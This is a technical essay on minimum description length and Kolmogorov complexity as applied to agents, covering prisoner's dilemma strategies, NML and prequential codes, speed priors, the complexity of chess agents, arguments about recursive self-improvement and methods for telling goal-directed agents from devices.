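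Writing out the moves takes 200 bits, one for each move. A shorter option is to describe the agent's policy, which game theorists call a strategy. A memory-one strategy depends only on what both players did in the previous round. It consists of a first move and a response to each of the four possible previous rounds, so it takes 5 bits to state. There are 32 such strategies, including copying the opponent's previous move.

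The description then gives the number of exceptions, which can be anything from 0 to 200, so stating it takes log 201, or about 7.7 bits. There are 64,684,950 ways to place four exceptions among 200 moves, so stating their positions takes about 25.9 bits. The receiver goes through the rounds in order, works out the strategy's move from the previous round, and reverses it wherever the list gives an exception. The whole description takes about 39 bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) uses the same two steps, a number followed by positions, to state which variables a statistical model includes.

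The receiver also needs to know that the 5 bits describe a memory-one strategy. A simple self-delimiting code for memory length takes 1 bit for no memory, 3 bits for one round, and 5 bits for two or three rounds. Adding the 3 bits for one round brings the total to 41.6 bits.

A strategy with a longer memory takes more bits to describe. With two rounds of memory, a strategy needs a first move, four responses for the second round and 16 for all later rounds, for a total of 21 bits. With three rounds, it needs 85 bits. The table shows what the total description length would be with these strategies if they left fewer exceptions.

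| Memory | Exceptions left | Bits for memory length and strategy | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 4 | 8 | 33.6 | 41.6 |
| Two rounds | 2 | 26 | 21.9 | 47.9 |
| Two rounds | 1 | 26 | 15.3 | 41.3 |
| Two rounds | 0 | 26 | 7.7 | 33.7 |
| Three rounds | 0 | 90 | 7.7 | 97.7 |

A two-round strategy shortens the total description only if it removes at least three of the four exceptions left by the memory-one strategy, and removing three saves a net 0.3 bits. A three-round strategy can't shorten the description of this record. It could only do that if the memory-one strategy left at least 18 exceptions and the longer memory removed them all.

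MDL can select a simple strategy for a short record and a more complex one for a longer record of the same agent. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 moves with 40 exceptions, which is the same rate as before. The two-round strategy still takes 18 more bits to describe, but it now has to remove only four of the 40 exceptions to make the total description shorter.

We can also enrich a model without giving it a longer memory, by splitting its list of exceptions. Suppose 20 of the agent's moves came just after the opponent defected, and all four exceptions were among them, so the agent sometimes forgave a defection. We could then list the exceptions after defections separately from the others. The two lists take 24.1 bits, 9.5 fewer than the 33.6 bits for a single list, though we need about one more bit to say that there are two lists. If all four exceptions had been among the other 180 moves, the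 separate lists would have taken 3.6 bits more than the single one.

The number of bits saved also measures the strength of the evidence. Grünwald and Roos describe the no-hypercompression inequality: if the data come from a distribution P, the chance that a code fixed in advance is shorter than P's own code by K bits or more is at most 2^(−K), where K is just a number of bits. If our agent had chosen its moves by flipping a fair coin, the coin-flip code would take 200 bits. The chance of another code saving 158 bits on those moves is at most 2^(−158), so luck can't explain the pattern. But a lead of 0.3 bits is no reason to prefer the two-round strategy.

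### Prequential codes

A prequential code encodes each item using the probability a predictor gives it, and the predictor updates on that item before predicting the next one. The code length is the predictor's total log loss. The receiver can run the same predictor on the items decoded so far, so the code needs no separate part for the model's parameters. Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid developed this approach independently in 1984.

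For our agent, we can keep the copying strategy and use Laplace's rule to predict at each move whether an exception will occur, counting exceptions instead of ones. Its total loss on the record is 33.6 bits, the same as the number of bits needed to state the number of exceptions and their positions, because the two methods give every record the same probability.

Grünwald and Roos add ½ to the count instead of 1, which makes the estimate (exceptions so far + ½)/(moves so far + 1). The estimate starts at one half, so the first move takes 1 bit to encode. After one regular move the estimate falls to one quarter, and a second regular move takes 0.4 bits. After 100 regular moves it is about 0.5%, so another regular move takes less than 0.01 bits, while an exception takes 7.7 bits. The whole record takes 32.5 bits wherever the four exceptions occur.

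Without the added ½, we would estimate the chance of an exception by its frequency so far. That estimate would be zero until the first exception, which would then have an infinite loss.

We could learn the strategy in the same way, by counting how the agent responded to each of the four possible previous rounds. Richer models have more responses to learn, so they predict poorly at first, and these poor predictions are the penalty for their complexity. MDL can therefore also be interpreted as selecting the model that best predicted each move from the moves before it. Grünwald and Roos compare this to cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting. Unlike cross-validation, a prequential code always predicts the next item from past ones.

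### The normalised maximum likelihood code

Both kinds of code still involve a choice, such as whether to add 1 or ½. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code removes this choice because it is defined as the code with the best worst-case performance.

Suppose a model contains many distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ, and let θ̂(x) be the value that gives the record x the highest probability. With hindsight, the best distribution in the model describes x in −log P(x given θ̂(x)) bits. No code can match this on every record, because the probabilities P(x given θ̂(x)) add up to more than 1 over all records. The NML distribution divides each of them by their sum:

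P_NML(x) = P(x given θ̂(x)) / Σ_y P(y given θ̂(y)),

where y runs over all possible records of the same length. The code length is therefore

−log P(x given θ̂(x)) + COMP, where COMP = log Σ_y P(y given θ̂(y)).

The first term measures how badly the model fits. COMP measures the model's complexity. It depends only on the model and the length of the record, and it is larger for models that can fit more of the possible records well.

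For the exceptions in our record, the best rate with hindsight is 4/200, or 2%, which gives 28.3 bits. The sum over all possible records of 200 moves is about 18.4, so COMP is 4.2 bits and the total is 32.5.

The NML code's regret against the best distribution in hindsight equals COMP on every record. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that NML has the minimax property, meaning that no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Any other distribution must give some record a lower probability than NML does, because NML's probabilities add up to 1 and the other distribution's can't add up to more. On that record, the other distribution's regret is higher than COMP.

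The next table shows the regret in bits of three codes for exceptions, for different numbers of exceptions in 200 moves.

| Code | No exceptions | 4 exceptions | 100 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and positions (Laplace's rule) | 7.7 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Prequential, adding ½ | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| NML | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Laplace's rule does best with 100 exceptions but worst with none. An analyst who expects few exceptions therefore has a reason to avoid it, although the difference is only a few bits.

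COMP can also be read as counting the behaviours we can distinguish using the data. Suppose our agent plays an opponent that always cooperates. The 32 memory-one strategies then produce only six different sequences of moves, because two of the four possible previous rounds never happen. For example, copying the opponent looks the same as always cooperating if both start with cooperation. If we leave out exceptions, COMP for these strategies is log 6, or 2.6 bits, instead of the 5 bits needed to specify one of the 32.

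Models with continuous parameters work similarly. Data on n items can determine a parameter only to a precision of about 1/√n, so encoding further digits doesn't help. Each parameter therefore takes about ½ log n bits to encode, plus an amount that depends on the form of the model but not on n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a popular shortcut, includes only the ½ log n term, so it treats models with the same number of parameters as equally complex.

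Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, shows how misleading this can be by comparing two theories of how people value lotteries. In expected utility theory, people value extra money less as they become richer. In dual theory, they value extra money the same however rich they are, but distort the probabilities. Each version has two parameters, but for an experiment with 50 lotteries, COMP is 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for dual theory. Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of noisy choices from each theory and tested how often different methods identified the source. When the source was expected utility, BIC identified it 48% of the time, cross-validation 68% and MDL 99%. When it was dual theory, every method succeeded at least 99% of the time.

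A model's complexity depends partly on the experiment, much as it depends on the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. In another simulation, with one-parameter versions of the theories, Cueva narrowed the range of payoffs. COMP for expected utility fell from 3.6 to 0.3 bits because different parameter values predicted almost the same choices. Cross-validation then identified expected utility only 56% of the time, compared with 99% for MDL. In all these simulations the true theory was one of the candidates, which real studies can't guarantee.

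NML can be hard to calculate because it sums over every possible record, and for many models with unbounded data that sum is infinite. It also usually requires the length of the record in advance, whereas prequential codes do not. For example, Grünwald and Roos calculate that for coin tosses, NML gives two zeros a probability of 0.4 if the record ends there, but slightly less if a third toss will follow.

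### How MDL differs from Bayesian inference and from K

A two-part code is close to Bayesian inference. If L(H) is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of H, the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the data. A Bayesian can also use a mixture of all the hypotheses in a model, and Grünwald shows that this never gives a longer description than the two-part code with the same prior.

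NML generally doesn't come from a prior, but for many standard models it becomes almost indistinguishable from a Bayesian mixture with the Jeffreys prior as the data grow. For coin tosses, that prior gives exactly the rule that adds ½ to the counts of heads and tails.

The larger difference is in what the weights mean. A Bayesian who gives a simple strategy a high prior probability believes that it is likely to be true, or at least that acting as if it were true will work well. In MDL, an analyst can give a simple strategy a short codeword just in the hope that it will predict well while there are few data. Grünwald and Roos call such a weighting a "luckiness function", because the analyst is lucky if the data suit it. They accept that the analyst still has to choose it and that the choice is often partly subjective.

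K differs from all these codes because it allows any computable description, which can be a disadvantage when we want to understand an agent. Suppose our agent's opponent is also a copier. The opponent's moves then repeat the agent's moves one round later, so a short program given the opponent's whole record could print almost all the agent's moves by reading one round ahead. The conditional complexity of the agent's moves would be tiny, whatever strategy the agent used. Our codes avoid this because they predict each move only from earlier rounds.

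MDL also separates structure from noise, which a single value of K doesn't do. In our description, 8 bits describe the agent's regular behaviour and 33.6 bits describe the exceptions. This division depends on which models are on the list. If the agent defected unexpectedly in rounds 50, 100, 150 and 200, a model with a clock could describe all four exceptions in a few bits, but they would count as noise under the memory-based models.

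### Does the choice of code make MDL arbitrary?

Critics object to MDL, as they do to universal priors, that any model looks simple under a suitable code. Grünwald replies that MDL restricts which codes we can use. For a given model, normalized maximum likelihood (NML) specifies the code, and the code lengths don't change if we parameterize the model differently. Cueva uses NML because it requires no prior over the distributions in a model.

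This reply works for choices within a model but not for the choice of which models to list. Someone still has to decide that memory length is a natural way to classify strategies and that a memory of one round should take 3 bits to name. In our example, a two-round strategy that leaves one exception wins narrowly, and changing the number of bits used to name a memory length by one could reverse that result. The same change couldn't make the literal record win, because that record is 158 bits longer.

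NML can also need extra assumptions when COMP is infinite. Cueva had this problem with data on real lottery choices, because a model whose predictions can be arbitrarily precise is infinitely complex. Cueva therefore set a minimum noise level based on the experiment, in which people chose between 20 evenly spaced amounts of money. This minimum is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of the experiment rather than from MDL.

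Grünwald describes MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that simple models are likely to be true. This is his answer to another criticism, that we have no reason to favour simple models because the world is complex. If a curve isn't a polynomial, for example, MDL selects polynomials of higher and higher degree as data accumulate, and these get closer to the curve.

MDL can be slow to switch to a richer model, though, because the model's early losses still count against it after it has started to predict better than the simple one. Grünwald and Roos describe a remedy called the switch distribution, which combines predictors that start with the simple model and change to the richer one at different times. After n moves, its total loss exceeds that of the predictor with the best switching time by at most about 2 log n bits, or 15 bits for 200 moves. Weighting the predictors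 more carefully reduces this further.

### What happens when every model is wrong?

Real agents rarely follow any strategy on a short list. Rissanen didn't see this as a problem, because a short description captures useful regularities whether or not any model is true. Grünwald and Roos agree that MDL still has a clear meaning when no model is true, but they report "rather unpleasant surprises" about its performance.

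In 2007, Grünwald and John Langford constructed an infinite list of wrong models from which MDL keeps selecting a poor one, however much data it has, even though another predicts better. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. With a finite list, MDL eventually selects the best model, but it can choose very bad ones even when the sample is fairly large. Rianne de Heide also found the problem in some real data sets.

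By the no-hypercompression inequality, another code is unlikely to compress the data to many fewer bits than a code based on the true distribution. The proofs that MDL works depend on this. If the true distribution isn't among the candidate models, the inequality doesn't apply to the best of them, so MDL may choose a worse model because it compresses the data better.

Grünwald and van Ommen's solution is to give the data less weight. They raise each probability to a power η, usually below 1, which multiplies every log loss by η. A method called Safe Bayes learns a suitable η from the data, which standard MDL and Bayesian methods can't do. The solution works for Bayesian codes, and Grünwald and Roos expect it to work for MDL codes in general. In our example, setting η to one half would roughly halve the number of bits needed for the exceptions' positions. Removing all four exceptions would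 then save about 13 bits, which is no longer enough to offset the extra 18 bits needed for a two-round strategy.

A simpler safeguard is to check whether the winning model gives a shorter description than writing out the data directly. Cueva did this with data from 96 people who played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each person stated a first move and a response to each possible move by the other player, which gives eight possible plans, or 3 bits per person without a model. In the best of five theories, people care partly about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. This theory allowed for the plans of 53 people, but a version that treated all other plans as equally unlikely needed 3.2 bits per person, more than the 3 bits needed without a model.

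When Cueva allowed for random errors that become less likely as they become more costly, the same theory needed only 2.7 bits per person. A rival theory with one more parameter could fit the plans of 54 people, but it could fit so many possible plans that it saved less than 0.01 bits per person. These figures count the model's complexity once for each person, because Cueva fitted the parameters to one plan at a time. For our agent, the complexity is counted only once across all 200 moves, so a long record of one agent can support a richer model than a single decision can.

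## What does it mean to call an agent simple or complex?

An agent can be simple in one sense and complex in another. One measure is the Kolmogorov complexity of its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. People also call an agent simple when its code is short, its goal is easy to state, the program that trained it is short, or it has few weights, the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. These quantities can differ by a factor of millions for a single agent.

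### Several sizes for one chess agent

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Suppose a similar agent has a 100-byte rule that recognises checkmate and assigns the reward, 50,000 bytes of training code, and a network with a billion bytes of weights. Any of these three figures could arguably be called the agent's size.

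The K of the policy is at most about 400,000 bits (50,000 bytes), although its weights take eight billion bits to store. A program of that length can run the training code to reproduce the weights and then use them to play chess. This assumes that the training code includes the rules of chess and generates its random numbers from a fixed starting value, so that it needs no outside input. K does not depend on how long the program runs, even if training takes months.

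If an agent learns from outside data, a program that reproduces its training must also contain that data. The Kolmogorov complexity of its policy is therefore at most the length of the training code plus the complexity of the data. For a model trained on terabytes of text, this sum can exceed the size of the weights, in which case the weights give a tighter bound.

The 100-byte goal doesn't determine the policy, since many policies pursue the same goal with varying success. For example, minimax search examines every possible continuation of the game and picks the best move, assuming that the opponent does the same. It needs only the rules, the checkmate test and a short search procedure, which would easily fit into 50,000 bytes. Minimax search plays perfectly, so the stronger player may well have the lower K, although no real computer could finish calculating its first move.

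### The length of the code

Suppose a programmer writes out a 10,000-bit program three times and lets the copies vote on each action, as engineers sometimes do to protect a system from damage. The code is now three times as long, but its K rises only by the bits needed to describe the copying and voting, and the policy stays the same. If the programmer instead added a comment of 10,000 random bits, which the machine skips, the K of the code would rise by about 10,000 bits, again without changing the policy.

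The Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's policy exceeds that of its code by at most a constant, because running the code produces the policy. The policy's complexity can be far lower than the code's, and no general method can determine how much lower.

Software engineers use other measures, such as the number of lines or the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through code. Each if-statement or loop adds one path. Kaminka and Zanbar (2021), in *Intelligent Agents are More Complex*, compared 118 software agents and 20 robot programs with 377 other projects. The agents were simulated football teams from the RoboCup competition, negotiating programs and chess engines. The agents' code had a higher average cyclomatic complexity per method (a named block of code) than software of comparable size in eight other fields, such as finance and graphics. The average for robot code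 fell in between.

Among the RoboCup teams that Kaminka and Zanbar examined, those with more complex code had worse results, but even the winners' code was more complex than standard practice recommends. This could mean that agents need complicated code, or that academics write it badly. Kaminka and Zanbar favour the first explanation, but this evidence for it is weak. Researchers and graduate students wrote most of the code for winning and losing teams alike, so comparing the teams doesn't show whether the task or the programmers' habits made the code complex.

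Cyclomatic complexity is also a poor guide to K. Code that tests for 1,000 situations with separate if-statements has a cyclomatic complexity of 1,001. Moving the same responses into a data table reduces this to about 1 without changing the policy.

Line counts can miss stored answers in the same way. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports the size of programs that coding agents wrote for six tasks, but its figures exclude data embedded in the programs. The correlation between a program's score and its size and complexity was strongest on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems, and slightly negative on the puzzle game 2048. Code length is therefore not a reliable sign of a program's quality.

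### How much information the weights contain

If a network's weights take up a billion bytes after training, they took up a billion bytes before it too, when a short program could generate them all. File size is therefore a poor measure of how much the network has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this amount by encoding the training process instead of the weights.

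Their simpler method uses a prequential code for the training data, which also specifies the final model. Subtracting the loss that the final model has on the same data from the length of this code leaves an estimate for the model alone:

information in the model ≈ the sum over all items of (loss when first seen − loss under the final model).

The amount of information a model has absorbed in training is the area between its loss curve and the curve's final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 10 to 4 bits per item over the first 500,000 items and then stays there. The average excess over those items is 3 bits, so the model has absorbed about 1.5 million bits. If it has a million weights of 16 bits each, the file that stores them takes up 16 million bits, more than ten times as much.

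The estimate is rough because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A slower method produces an actual code for the model. It trains the model on data that a second network generates and counts the bits needed to specify those data. The first method usually gave estimates several times larger, but both gave mostly the same ranking of data sets by how much information each put into a model.

Finzi and colleagues wanted to explain where the information in AlphaZero's weights comes from. In terms of K, there is hardly any to explain. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

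K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

so no amount of self-play can produce weights much more complex than the rules and the training code. But someone with limited computing time can't get from the rules to the trained weights without doing the training. Finzi and colleagues therefore define a quantity called epiplexity. Among programs that run within a time limit, they take the one that gives the shortest two-part code for the data. The epiplexity is the length of that program.

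Experiments with cellular automata show that the length of the rule behind a dataset doesn't determine how much a model learns from it. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that repeatedly updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so each can be described in 8 bits. Researchers trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict as well as possible and absorbed little information. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation and absorbed much more information.

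### Counting running time

Levin proposed a measure that includes running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log of p's running time) over all programs p that output x.

Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program. This matches a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, we run every program of length L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the phase in which x first appears.

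A speed prior applies the same idea to probabilities. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber proposed that everything a computer cannot produce within t steps should have a total prior probability of 1/t. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show that Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length L and running time t a weight of about 2^(−2L)/t. They propose a variant with weight 2^(−L)/t, which corresponds directly to Kt.

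Whether searching for an answer is simpler than storing it can depend on which of these measures we use. Suppose an agent has to answer a question whose answer is 100 bits long. A 60-bit search program tries every candidate until one passes a test, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A program that stores the answer is 120 bits long and takes about one step per bit. The table compares the two programs for one such question and for 1,000 of them. The last column is minus the logarithm of the program's weight in Schmidhuber's prior. Lower numbers are better in every column.

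| Questions | Program | Length | Length + log time | 2 × length + log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| 1 | Stored answer | 120 | 127 | 247 |
| 1,000 | Search | 60 | 170 | 230 |
| 1,000 | Stored answers | 100,020 | 100,037 | 200,057 |

For one question, search is shorter, but the stored answer does better under Kt. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, which puts search ahead again. These differences are between 27 and 60 bits, so choosing another universal machine could reverse any of them. For 1,000 questions, search is far ahead on every measure, because taking 1,000 times as many steps adds only 10 bits. The post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* makes the related argument that if the tasks are varied enough, priors that favour short programs and priors that favour fast ones both select programs that learn to do new tasks.

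Kt penalizes slowness only mildly. If an exhaustive search of chess takes 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, or about 10¹²⁰, its running time adds only 400 bits. The search would still count as far simpler than a network described by its eight billion bits of weights. A fixed time limit, like the one in the definition of epiplexity, is much stricter. A limit of 2⁵⁰ steps rules out both the chess search and the search in our table, leaving only the stored answers.

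Including time also makes the prior computable, unlike Solomonoff's. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on their variant makes at most a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, where the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length. By Putnam's argument, the predictor must do badly on some other computable sequences, but these all take longer than polynomial time to generate. The known method for calculating the prior is too slow to be practical, since its running time grows doubly exponentially.

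### Rating a task by the policies that succeed at it

A complex environment doesn't always require a complex agent. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes an environment that shows the agent an incompressible sequence of bits and rewards it for copying each one. The environment and the agent's actions both have high Kolmogorov complexity, but the policy of copying each bit is simple. Conversely, chess has short rules but is hard to play well. Hernández-Orallo therefore rates the difficulty of a task by the complexity of the policies that succeed at it.

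The most obvious measure is the lowest K of any policy that earns the maximum reward, but it is fragile because a much simpler policy may do almost as well. In one of his illustrations, the best policy has a complexity of 30, but some with a complexity of 14 earn nearly the same reward. Also, we can rarely examine every policy, so a larger sample may turn up a slightly better one with a very different complexity.

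Hernández-Orallo instead looks at how reward is distributed across policies of every complexity. We draw policies at random, each with probability proportional to 2^(−K). The difficulty is the logarithm of the number of draws we need for an even chance of finding a policy that is good enough. A policy might count as good enough if it closes at least 75% of the gap between the average reward and the maximum, which he calls a tolerance of 25%.

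He tested this on cellular automata with a ring of 21 cells. The agent sits on one cell, sees that cell and its two neighbours, and can move or change the cell's value before each update. It earns more reward when more ones are nearby. He wrote the policies in a small language with six instructions and estimated their complexity with a file compressor, so his figures are description lengths rather than K.

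For rule 110, the complexity of the best policy was 3 when every policy started with a fresh ring and 7 when each policy inherited the ring from the previous one. Increasing the sample from 1,900 to 9,500 policies then raised it to 15. The new measure was steadier for three of the four rules tested, but for rule 110 the difficulty at a tolerance of 25% rose from 3.1 to 8.9 with the larger sample.

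In both samples, rule 164 was the hardest of the four rules for an agent at a tolerance of 25%, even though it produces the most compressible pattern without one. In the larger sample, finding a good enough policy took about 670 draws for rule 164 and about 13 for rule 184. The complexity of an environment's behavior without an agent was therefore a poor guide to how hard the environment was for an agent.

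### Trading reward for simplicity

We can also give up some reward in exchange for a simpler plan. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, look for the sequence of actions that maximises

total reward − β × K(actions),

where β sets how many units of reward one bit is worth.

Dynamic programming, the usual method for planning, doesn't work here. It plans backwards from the last step, which requires the total to be a sum of separate contributions from each step. Stefansson and Johansson prove that K can't be split up this way. The number of bits a move adds depends on the other moves, since a twelfth step to the right is easy to describe after eleven earlier ones but may not be after a mixed sequence.

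One of their algorithms uses dynamic programming to find all the plans with the maximum reward, then searches these for one with low complexity. For a robot crossing a room of 60 by 60 squares from corner to corner, it found plans that alternate between moving right and down. Their other algorithm divides the plan into stages of 12 moves and limits the estimated complexity of each stage, which makes dynamic programming possible again.

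Under the tightest limit, the robot could only repeat a single action throughout each stage. When the goal was in the middle of the room, the robot could stop there only from squares that were a multiple of 12 steps away in each direction. From some other squares it passed back and forth over the goal, and from the rest it never reached the goal. With a slightly looser limit, one robot reached the goal by a detour along the wall. Each stage of this route was simple, but the whole route was more complex than a direct one. With an even looser limit, the robots went almost straight to the goal.

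These failures come from limiting the complexity of the actions. If the goal is five squares to the right, the robot needs five steps and then seven waits, which the tightest limit doesn't allow. But a policy of moving towards the goal and stopping there is short, and it works from every square. All the robots could have succeeded if the limit had been on the complexity of the policy instead.

### Does an agent's complexity limit its self-improvement?

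Some researchers expect AI systems to write better versions of themselves, which then write still better versions. The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a Twitter user's argument that this is impossible. The user defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world correctly. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher K. But a program can't output another program with a higher K than its own, so it can't write a more intelligent successor.

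A program that runs without input can write a successor that is more complex than itself by at most a constant. If p writes q, then a description of p plus a short instruction to run it is also a description of q. So K(q) is at most K(p) + c, where c doesn't depend on p or q.

A better predictor doesn't necessarily have a higher K. The reply to Anton points out that an ideal Bayesian predictor needs only a short program to specify its prior, while a worse predictor can make errors in an arbitrary pattern that takes many bits to describe. One commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program could store a hundred measurements of the ball's path and draw straight lines between them. Another could calculate a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and this program would be both shorter and more accurate.

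The argument works better if we assume that p is the shortest program that predicts as accurately as it does. Any more accurate program then has at least the same K, so p has only the constant c as room to improve. However, a program that people wrote is unlikely to be the shortest possible for its accuracy. AlphaZero had plenty of room to improve. Its training code went from random play to superhuman play without outside data, and the K of the result stayed within the bound that the code had set from the start.

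The limit on K also rises when an agent receives information. If p reads data d before writing q, then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + K(d) + c.

Commenters on the post add that an agent can consult outside sources such as Wikipedia, and that a universal machine's interpreter has a small, fixed K but can behave like any program when given the right data. An agent can also improve without K changing, by finding a faster program that makes the same predictions or by getting better hardware.

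But more complexity doesn't guarantee improvement. A gigabyte of coin flips raises the limit on K by about eight billion bits, at least as much as a gigabyte of measurements would, but nothing in it could help the successor predict the world.

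## When is a goal the shortest description of what a system does?

We can describe a system by listing what it does in every situation, or by stating a goal and letting the receiver work out the actions. The goal is shorter if the system faces many situations and acts in nearly all of them as a planner with that goal would. This gives us a way to decide when to treat something as an agent. It helps much less with finding out what the agent wants, because opposite goals can produce the same behaviour and have almost the same length.

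### Lookup tables and goals

A lookup table stores one action for each situation. If a robot in a maze can move in four directions, a table of its moves takes 2 bits per square, which is 200 bits for a maze of 100 squares and two million bits for a maze of a million. By the counting argument, almost no such table has a much shorter description.

Now suppose the robot always takes the shortest route to the exit. Anyone with a map can reproduce its moves using a program that contains the goal of reaching the exit and a planner that searches the map for the shortest route. If this program is 1,000 bits long, it is shorter than the table only for mazes of more than 500 squares. The program also works in other mazes, while the table needs a new entry for every new square.

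The saving from describing a system by its goal depends on its policy, not its code. A program that plays noughts and crosses by minimax search therefore has the same policy complexity K as one that looks up the same moves in a table. If we changed the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax program could adapt but the table could not. To capture this difference, we have to treat the rules as part of what the agent observes, so that the table needs entries for every possible set of rules.

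Stating a goal doesn't always make a description shorter. For any table, we can write a reward function that gives 1 for the action in the table and 0 for every other action. The robot maximises this reward, but the reward function contains the whole table. A goal compresses the policy only if it is short compared with the list of situations.

A policy can also be simple without pursuing a goal. A robot that always moves left has a very short description, but when it reaches a wall it keeps pushing against it and doesn't try to get around. We could say that its goal is to move left, but that is no shorter than the rule "move left". A robot that chooses its moves with a short pseudo-random number generator is simple too, and no goal about the maze helps to describe what it does. We therefore need to compare the shortest description that uses a goal with the shortest one that doesn't.

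### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. It started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of, while the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. But this goal saves bits only as far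 as it predicts the network's moves, and every departure from perfect play takes extra bits to describe.

Orseau and colleagues use the word "device" for a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and "agent" for one described by a goal. They build a device mixture over many rules and an agent mixture over many goals, which give the observed actions the probabilities M_d and M_g. If devices and agents start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

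P(agent given the actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. There are 24 such contexts and four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴ deterministic rules, or about 280 trillion. The device mixture estimates how the system behaves in each context by counting the system's moves, using a version of Laplace's rule for four outcomes.

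An agent in this experiment knows the map and tries to reach one particular balloon. It takes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Averaging over all values of ε gives the same code length as stating the number of bad moves and their positions, which is how we encoded exceptions in the prisoner's dilemma. The description must also specify which move the agent took when several were equally good or equally bad. Naming the goal adds at most ln 4 (about 1.4) nats.

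The table shows each mixture's total log loss (negative log likelihood) on six paths, in natural log units (about 1.44 bits each). Lower numbers are better.

| What the system did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
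| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A predictor that gives all four moves equal probability loses 1.39 units per step, or 34.7 units over 25 steps. The agent mixture lost more than that on the system that ran in circles, so none of the four goals helped predict its moves. For the system that went straight to a balloon, the agent mixture's lead of 6.9 units makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

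An agent doesn't have to be efficient. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. The balloon was hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule predicted the path even less well.

For the random moves, uniform guessing would have lost 138.6 units, less than either mixture. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the system was a device, because it allows only two possibilities, device or agent. As with MDL, users therefore need to check whether the more probable hypothesis compresses the record at all.

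The system that changed its target headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching it. Its result depends on the assumption that agents can change goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal at step t with a probability of 1/(t + 1). Without this switching prior, the agent mixture's loss was 92.1 instead of 30.3, much higher than the device mixture's. The same moves can count for or against agency, depending on whether the list includes agents that change goals.

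The wall-following result has a similar limitation. The figure of 45.6 shows that wanting a balloon is a poor explanation, but the list didn't include the goal of avoiding walls. Orseau and colleagues argue that this goal is no longer an appealing explanation once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That seems reasonable, but the experiment didn't measure it.

### Which goals and rules are on the list?

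We can't avoid such choices by including every computable rule in the device mixture, weighted by a universal prior, because a planner combined with a goal is itself a computable rule. If an interpreter for agents takes 1,000 bits, the mixture can imitate any agent for about 1,000 extra bits. The agent description can then never be shorter by more than about 1,000 bits, however long we watch.

A universal prior over reward functions causes the opposite problem. As with the lookup table, we can turn any deterministic rule into a goal that takes only slightly more bits to describe. If both lists are unrestricted, each can therefore imitate much of the other, and the difference in description length between agents and devices becomes small compared with the length of a long record.

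Orseau and colleagues suggest using a speed prior for devices, so that a device imitating a planner is also penalized for its running time. Agents would still get no penalty for the time they spend planning, which could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving a goal of L bits a weight of 2^(−2L) instead of 2^(−L). The correction is rough, and they don't derive the factor of two.

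*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares goals with random behaviour rather than with rules. It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on the cheese has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

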